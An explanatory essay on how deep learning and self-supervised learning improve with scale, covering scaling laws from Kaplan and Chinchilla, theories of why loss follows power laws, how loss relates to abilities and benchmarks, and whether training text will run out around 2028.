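# How capable deep learning may become over the next 20 to 30 years, and whether self-supervised learning will keep improving

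## What exactly is being predicted, and where do things stand in late 2026?

Deep learning is a way to build artificial intelligence programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use it, from chatbots to image generators. Its most productive form since about 2020 has been self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict hidden or future parts of its data from the rest, so people don't have to label the data. These networks have improved as developers gave them more data and computing power, regularly enough that formulas called scaling laws can describe the trend. Many researchers expect this improvement to continue, so they expect the systems of the 2040s and 2050s to be far more capable than those of 2026.

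### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. To process text, software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number. The network passes the numbers through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and sends the total onward after a small adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. A large model has many billions of weights, and training changes them.

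Training usually starts from random weights, and so from useless output. A number called the loss measures how wrong the output is, and a procedure called gradient descent brings it down. For every weight, the procedure works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves the weight a small step in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

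The computer repeats this over an enormous number of examples, and useful internal features form without anyone designing them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network, where the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Most leading models now use the transformer, an arrangement of layers with a mechanism for giving more weight to the most relevant parts of the input.

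### Learning from data without labels

Suppose a network is learning to predict the next word in the sentence "The lion chases the antelope across the savanna." It receives "The lion chases the" and must give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true word, so if the network gives "antelope" a probability of 0.10, the loss is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make "antelope" more likely in this context. At a probability of 0.20, the loss would be 1.61. The network then predicts "across" from the first five words, and so on, so eight words of ordinary text supply seven exercises with the answers included.

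Doing this well takes more than grammar. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an essay by the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, uses a similar sentence with both animals blanked out. To fill the gaps, a system has to represent that lions and cheetahs chase antelope on the savanna, while cats chase mice in kitchens.

The same method applies to video. Developers can hide the end of a clip in which a ball rolls toward the edge of a table, and train a network to produce the missing frames. A good prediction requires something like knowledge of gravity. According to the Meta essay, video is harder than text because a network can score every word in a vocabulary but not every possible frame, of which there are infinitely many. If the network must produce a single answer, it tends toward the average of the plausible ones, which is a blur.

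Supervised learning needs a person to supply the answer, for example the label "cow" on a photograph. Reinforcement learning needs no answer, only a reward after the fact: the program passed its tests, or the game ended in a win. Both methods give the network much less to learn from per example, and this was the core of LeCun's early case for self-supervision. At a leading machine learning conference in 2016, as Analytics India Magazine recounts, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning was the bulk of it, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. (According to Synced (2019), LeCun began to favor the term "self-supervised" in 2018.)

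The argument behind the cake is that the more a machine has to predict from each example, the larger the network that a given number of examples can train. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) estimated the information at a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in self-supervised learning. The low end of the supervised range matches picking one label out of 1,000, which conveys log₂(1,000) bits, or just under 10.

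The top figure counts everything there is to predict, whether or not it is worth learning. Most of the bits in a video frame describe details like the exact texture of leaves. Text, where self-supervision succeeded first, offers far fewer than millions of bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a passage of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 17,000, not far above LeCun's upper figure for supervised learning. Text's greater advantage was probably its supply, because people had already written trillions of words, and every one of them could serve as a target without being labeled. LeCun (2024) later took a narrower view, holding in *Objective-Driven AI* that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data.

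### From base model to finished system

Current models combine all three kinds of learning, roughly in the proportions of the cake. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

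Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers first train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to requests, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then apply reinforcement learning, where the reward is based on human preferences between answers or on an automatic check. Automatic checks work well for mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning with these checks has produced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power on each question.

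How much of the final ability comes from each stage is partly a matter of interpretation. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki takes the strong view that pretraining creates the abilities and later techniques mostly draw them out. He also concedes that written-out reasoning adds a great deal of capability without lowering the pretraining loss at all. For a forecast, the practical difference is that pretraining depends on a supply of data to predict, while reinforcement learning depends on tasks whose results can be scored.

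### Frontier systems in December 2026

The strongest public models now work as agents, which plan, use software tools and check their results over long stretches without a person directing each step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on loosely specified engineering tasks for days and direct hundreds of copies of itself, sometimes more than a thousand. The model scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, it scores 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version. Its score for controlling robots in a simulation rose from 27.6% to 64.9% between the same two versions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant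 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Models have also begun to settle well-known open problems in mathematics.

Results are much weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. OpenAI's internal figures are also lower than the benchmark horizon would suggest. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.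 In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from similar data that benchmarks favor tidy tasks and badly overstate what AI can do in real work. The gap between benchmarks and real work does look real, but it is less clear that progress is slow, since the figure for two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

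### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

A forecast might be that self-supervised learning will keep improving, that deep learning will keep improving whatever the method, or that AI will reach human level by a certain year. People often cite evidence for one of these forecasts as if it supported the others.

OpenAI's recent figures show how much the first two can diverge. Pachocki's essay gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, meaning their average next-token loss on text kept out of training, in this case OpenAI's own code. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's products still improved enormously in those years, almost entirely through post-training and the shift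 to reasoning models, so their improvement did not show that self-supervised learning was advancing at the same pace.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to the loss data and find that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these figures from inside a closed laboratory as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. They count against the idea that pretraining had stopped improving by 2025, though they come from one company and one modest set of code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction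 the change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later drop look more sudden.

We can't simply extend either trend line to 2050. OpenAI's models have reached a loss of about 0.76. If that kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in less than five years, but zero is impossible because no one can predict text perfectly. At the older rate, it would take more than 30 years to reach zero. We can therefore learn a good deal from the recent data about whether pretraining still works, but very little about where its improvement will end.

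A prediction of human-level AI by a given year depends on what counts as human level. A date for machines that do most desk work will be earlier than a date for machines that do every job, including plumbing. Whether the prediction comes true also doesn't depend only on self-supervised learning. Another method might reach human level first, or the loss might fall every year until 2056 and still leave important abilities missing.

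### What the long-range prediction depends on

People who expect far more capable systems in the 2040s and 2050s usually rely on five linked claims: the supply of data and computing power will keep growing, loss will keep falling as they grow, lower loss will bring new abilities, the method lacks no essential ingredient, and no outside event such as a war, a financial collapse or a legal limit will stop the growth.

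The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others. The best-measured link is that loss falls with scale. But every dataset contains some randomness that no model can predict, and OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know how much. As models near that limit, loss must fall more slowly. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger jumps in ability at that point, which would keep the forecast on track, but this has not yet been shown.

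Researchers can match a model's loss to its abilities in hindsight, but they have been poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and major results in mathematics came at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels, and he does not claim to know what will appear at 0.70. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) makes a related point using a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table does not mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. On this argument, what models fail at in 2026 is weak evidence about what they will be able to do in 2046.

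It is harder to test whether an ingredient is missing. The human brain is a physical system that learns everything people do, and it needs far less data than machines use. LeCun and Misra noted that a person learns to drive in about 20 hours, while thousands of hours of human driving had not been enough for machines. Better learning algorithms are therefore possible, but developers may not find them, and more data and computing power may not make up for their absence. As for outside events, some of the pressure to hold back now comes from within the industry. In his essay, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to push loss below set limits until they can better understand and monitor their models.

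A forecast over 20 to 30 years depends on every link holding or being replaced. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The whole chain would then hold with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each failed link had an even chance of being replaced, each step would succeed 90% of the time and the whole chain 59% of the time. Such a replacement has already happened once, when reinforcement learning and longer reasoning sustained progress during the years in which OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so a replacement may keep up the pace in some fields but not in others.

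The length of the forecast also matters. A trend with a 3% chance of breaking each year has about an 86% chance of lasting five years but only a 47% chance of lasting 25. Even the next few years are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its recent rate, or speeds up dramatically. But 25 years also leave time to recover from a break. A shortage of chips or data that would make a forecast for 2030 wrong might delay the progress predicted for 2050 by only a few years.

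## Why does self-supervised learning improve as it is scaled up?

To measure how loss falls with scale, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss and fit a curve to the results. The curve is usually close to a power law, meaning that each time the model size or the amount of text grows by the same factor, the loss, or the part of it that training can remove, shrinks by the same percentage.

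### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary). The training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither data nor compute was the bottleneck, the loss followed

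L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling takes off about 5%. Data and compute gave curves of the same kind, while the shape of the network, deep and narrow or shallow and wide, made very little difference. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening within their range, though they noted that the loss had to flatten somewhere before zero.

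Kaplan's group also calculated that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. Its results came from more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for lowering the learning rate whatever the length of the run, which distorted the comparison between short and long runs. When the schedule matches the length of the run, model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

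DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took roughly the same compute. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

### What a hundred times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one formula:

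L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β the extra loss from learning from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

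The table applies the formula to the two DeepMind models and to two larger, hypothetical ones. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, since training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
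| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's size and data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Ten times both again | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little data. The lower rows show that using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the compute, halves the loss above the floor, but total loss falls by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above the floor again, but this time the gain is only 0.06. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens, a loss of 1.81 to choosing among 6.1, and the floor to choosing among 5.4.

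Steady proportional gains therefore need exponentially growing inputs. At these exponents, doubling the compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 10%. If a laboratory then adds the same amount of compute again, instead of doubling, it cuts the remaining loss above the floor by about 6%, and adding that amount once more cuts it by about 4%.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants. They recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added another error. The original error margins were also far too narrow. Margins that tight would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. While the faulty fit implied about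 70 training tokens per parameter, the corrected one implies about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

With the corrected constants, the first hundredfold step reduces the loss above the floor from 0.157 to 0.069. The main lesson still holds, but much less improvement remains than the old formula implied. The old formula even predicts a total loss of 1.81 for the larger model, which is slightly below the corrected floor and so should be impossible, though the floor has a standard error of 0.03. Two fits to largely the same experiments can thus disagree about how much improvement remains, which is the most important quantity for a forecast for 2050.

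### Why a power law?

Most explanations attribute the scaling curve to the structure of the data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the observation that real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw form allows. Photographs of a face, for example, differ mainly in pose, expression and lighting, although each has millions of pixels. If the data vary in d independent ways, a larger network can divide this d-dimensional space into smaller pieces and fit each one separately, but halving the width of the pieces takes 2^d times as many of them. If the squared error within a piece shrinks with the fourth power of its width, the loss falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters in the network. With d = 10, a tenfold larger network would cut the loss by 60%, and with d = 40 by only 21%. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation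 in artificial tasks where they could set d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponent for dataset size to d.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers another account, in which a network learns separate, indivisible skills, starting with the most frequently useful. The paper assumes that the k-th skill matters in a share of cases proportional to k^−(α+1). Once the network has learned the first n skills, its remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose shares add up to an amount proportional to n^−α. A network twice as large has room for twice as many skills, so loss also falls as a power of size. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed this pattern. The networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

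The geometric and skill-based accounts may be two cases of one theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) models data as points that either join into a continuous surface or stay in separate clusters. In the first case, the surface's geometry determines the scaling exponent. In the second, the clusters behave like skills.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted exponents from measurements of text. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, so it takes more data to distinguish their relation from chance. The strength of the relation falls as n^−β, where n is the distance in tokens (this β is unrelated to Hoffmann's). Random noise in the measurement falls as P^(−1/2), where P is the number of training tokens. A model can therefore use context up to a distance that grows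 as P^(1/2β). As the context length n grows, the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as n^−γ. Substituting the usable distance for n gives a data exponent of γ/(2β).

For a collection of simple children's stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. For Wikipedia articles it was 0.141. Small transformers trained from scratch matched both predictions within the error margins. At these exponents, halving the loss above the floor takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 136 times as much for Wikipedia. But the test reached only contexts of a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens with contexts above 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at that scale.

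Researchers also disagree about whether the data must contain power laws for scaling laws to appear. Word frequencies follow a power law called Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from Zipf's law under stated assumptions. But according to Cagnetta's summary, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law scaling even for networks trained on random walks through graphs, where the data contain no power laws.

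*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a reason why the data might matter less. A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens, and even more concepts, as directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so the directions must overlap, which causes errors. When a network represents many more directions than it has dimensions, the squared overlap is inversely proportional to the network's width, almost regardless of how often each concept occurs. Four families of open models fit this pattern. It also agrees with Chinchilla. If depth and width grow together, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of width, which gives an exponent near one third.

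Over 25 years, a steeper scaling curve would probably matter more than any single improvement in efficiency, but no one has yet found a way to produce one on demand. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep networks may share one exponent for a given dataset, so a better design within that class would lower the loss without changing the slope. They also think an undiscovered class of methods could have a larger exponent, which would make the curve steeper.

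### How far a fitted law reaches

None of these theories guarantees that a fitted curve continues beyond the data. Some curves bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, collected cases in which performance stays flat and then rises steeply, as in arithmetic, or gets worse for a while as scale grows before it improves again. They replaced the single power law with several segments joined by smooth breaks. With one break, the formula is

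y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here x is the scale, y is the error, and a is the floor on the error. The slope is c₀ well before the break at d₁ and c₀ + c₁ well after it, and f₁ sets how gradual the change is. A curve with enough segments can fit almost any data, so a fair test is how well the law extrapolates. The broken law extrapolated best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no other law did so on more than 14% and 10%, respectively. But the points used for fitting usually extended close to the break, and the law can't predict a sharp break that lies far beyond them.

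Even if the scaling curve has no break, the data may not be enough to determine its shape. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for every version of Hoffmann's formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs.

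The form of the equation also affects its accuracy. Hoffmann's formula adds a penalty for limited model size to a penalty for limited data, as if the two were independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found that this formula is least accurate when a small model is trained on a lot of data or a large model on very little. The paper instead raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which lets them interact. This cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on the largest held-out runs from the paper's own experiments, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another group's data.

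Careful forecasts can still be accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) includes a test on Delphi, an open set of 88 training runs that share one recipe. The 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP were used for fitting, and the other seven, which went up to 10²³ FLOP (333 times more), were used for testing. The Delphi team's forecast differed from the measured loss by 0.018 on average, and a plain Chinchilla fit differed by 0.149. For comparison, the total gain from a hundredfold increase in the worked example was 0.12.

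Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, it grows by a factor of 300 in about four years, so a forecast for 2050 must extend the curve far beyond the range researchers have tested. The forecast must also assume that the data stay similar. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance of model size and data for web pages and for computer code, but only when the model saw each text once, a condition that would no longer hold if text ran short.

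### From loss to ability

Loss predicts a model's useful abilities less reliably than scale predicts its loss. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones. They have disputed for years whether these jumps are real, because the answer depends largely on how performance is measured.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves about 3%, at 90% about 35% and at 98% about 82%. As accuracy per step improves gradually, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Critics of emergence think many reported jumps arise this way, and that giving partial credit would make them disappear.

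Michaud and colleagues give reasons to think some jumps are real. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in the Pythia family of open models, which ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one size, as if the model had acquired a single missing skill. For most, it improved at several sizes. Some abilities probably do appear abruptly, while others improve gradually and only seem to jump because they are scored as all or nothing. Giving partial credit would warn forecasters earlier in the gradual cases. Jumps in all-or-nothing scores would still matter, though, because a program with one fatal error fails.

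A single test also makes a poor ruler for long periods, because models soon score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched 38 tests together using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their equation is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that test respond to capability. σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they were given.

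The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, and gave that test a slope of 1. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande results of 83% and 93%. On harder tests, the same gap produces a much larger difference in results.

The capability of the best models rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). Compute grew exponentially over the same years, so the result fits the lesson of the worked example. It doesn't show how compute will translate into capability in the future. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by a fixed factor, exponential growth in effective compute brings only linear progress. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it will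 rise exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider either outcome possible, along with anything in between.

Ho and colleagues warn that no single number fully describes a model. Anthropic's models, for example, did better than the equation predicted on a programming test and worse on one that required interpreting images. Interpreting the scores is a larger problem for long forecasts. Extending the trend to 2050 would give a capability of about 16, and nobody knows what a system with that score could do.

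### Does pretraining still pay?

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, and many users thought the improvement small for the price. On Ho and colleagues' scale it scored 2.09, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. It was clearly better than its predecessors, but its lead of 0.49 over the original GPT-4, released almost two years before, was less than half of what the usual pace would have produced. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model already five months old, scored 2.16. By then, post-training had become a cheaper way to gain ability than a larger pretraining run.

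Loss did fall sharply in OpenAI's later base models, from about 0.9 to 0.76, but the size of the advance depends on the unknown floor. At Hoffmann's exponents, the drop would be equivalent to using about three times as much compute if the floor were zero, and about 65 times as much if it were 0.6. Those exponents come from different text, so the figures only illustrate how much the floor matters. The Delphi runs add some evidence from outside the large companies. The largest run came close to its forecast, but it used only about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute.

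Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the ability of models to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This suggests pretraining still adds something that longer written reasoning does not fully replace. However, this is a correlation, and newer base models also differ from older ones in data and design.

### Images and video

Self-supervised models of images and video also improve with scale, but the evidence is less clear than for text. The image networks in Caballero and colleagues' main comparison learned from labeled photographs, so those results show that scale helps vision but not that self-supervision helps. The paper also reports accurate extrapolations for image generators, video generators and systems that match pictures with text, all of which can learn without hand-made labels.

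Two of Meta's recent models, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, both from 2025, use a different kind of self-supervision. DINOv3 has about 7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.7 billion images, while V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video. They predict an internal summary of an image or a hidden part of a video, which a second copy of the network produces. Because they don't predict pixels, they don't have to model details such as the texture of leaves. But the target changes as the network learns, so a lower loss in one model than in another need not mean better understanding, and there is no equivalent of E that all models share.

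Researchers must judge self-supervised vision models by what they can do after training, such as recognizing actions or outlining objects. Larger networks and more data have improved performance on these tasks, but scaling alone has not always been enough. In DINOv3, long training improved the recognition of whole images but degraded the detail needed to outline objects, until Meta changed the training method to preserve it. Forecasts that rely on video to continue the progress made with text therefore have a shorter and less consistent record to draw on.

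## Will self-supervised learning run out of data?

Self-supervised learning needs no labels, but it does need data, and people write new text far more slowly than companies add computing power. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The best amount of training data rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year and must eventually exceed the supply of text.

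### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They start from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, shows that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

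These inputs are all uncertain. When Villalobos and colleagues varied them all, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Epoch AI, the research institute behind the paper, then adjusted the stock for quality and repeated use. Much of the web is spam or boilerplate, so Epoch judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without harming the model. But developers can train on the same text several times, which has roughly the same effect as having three to five times as much text. With both adjustments, Epoch estimates an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

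### When would a training run use it all?

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so the run would take

6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run that uses up the text would take 54 times as much compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard from November 2026. At that rate, a 54-fold increase takes log 54 ÷ log 5, or about 2.5 years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the text would run out at the start of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated a median date of 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032.

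The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. Its last row covers overtraining, in which a developer trains a smaller model on more text than is optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

| Stock | Tokens per parameter | Compute that uses it up (FLOP) | Date at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | Start of 2028 |
| 100 trillion | 20 | 3 × 10²⁷ | Summer 2026 |
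| 1,000 trillion | 20 | 3 × 10²⁹ | Mid-2029 |
| 300 trillion | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | End of 2026 |

At the present rate of growth, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of data changes the date it runs out by less than three years. Likewise, any remedy that made the supply ten times larger would delay the shortage by less than three years.

Pretraining has probably fallen behind this schedule. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was cheaper and OpenAI did not have enough spare chips for a much larger run. Josh You of Epoch AI did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, but Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, infers from the size of data centers that the largest models of 2026 reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷. Nesov projects that the largest models will be below 2.7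 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and above it in 2029.

However, newer models also need more text. Many are sparse, so only part of the network processes each token, and Nesov estimates that the best ratio for them is 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter. A training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need about 160 trillion tokens. The largest datasets disclosed by 2024 held around 15 trillion. Leading companies now rarely publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how close these companies are to the limit.

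### Reading the same text again

Each pass through a dataset is called an epoch. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues ran the first large study of repeated data in language model training. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that training for about four epochs was almost as good as using fresh text, that gains continued to about 16 epochs, and that they had ended by 40.

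Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with a model of the same size that saw only new text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

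epochs, which is between five and six at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. If there are 100 trillion usable tokens on the web and a model reads them five times, with the 400 trillion repeats worth half as much as fresh text, the total is worth 300 trillion. The headline estimate therefore already includes most of what repetition can offer, and we shouldn't count it twice.

Repeating data also helped only up to a point. Chai and Xiong estimated from fitted curves that, with half a billion unique tokens, a model reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Any further compute, whether for a larger model or more epochs, made the loss worse because the model began to memorize its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

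### Spending compute to save data

That ceiling depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With the usual settings, larger models soon got worse. The researchers fixed this by strengthening weight decay, which discourages memorizing by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. The best value was about 30 times the standard one. Loss then fell steadily as the model grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the usual method.

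Kim's group did better still with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models that average their predictions. Each member learns somewhat different patterns from the same text. By extrapolation, they estimated that an ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, which the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual method with 3.75 times as much data. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but they also trained a single model of 300 million parameters on text generated by an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

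In a second experiment they gave an existing model more training on mathematics. Eight copies combined, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens got 39.2%. But the larger run used another group's settings. Better settings alone had raised the score on the small dataset from 30.6% to 35.8%, so part of the saving in data came from tuning.

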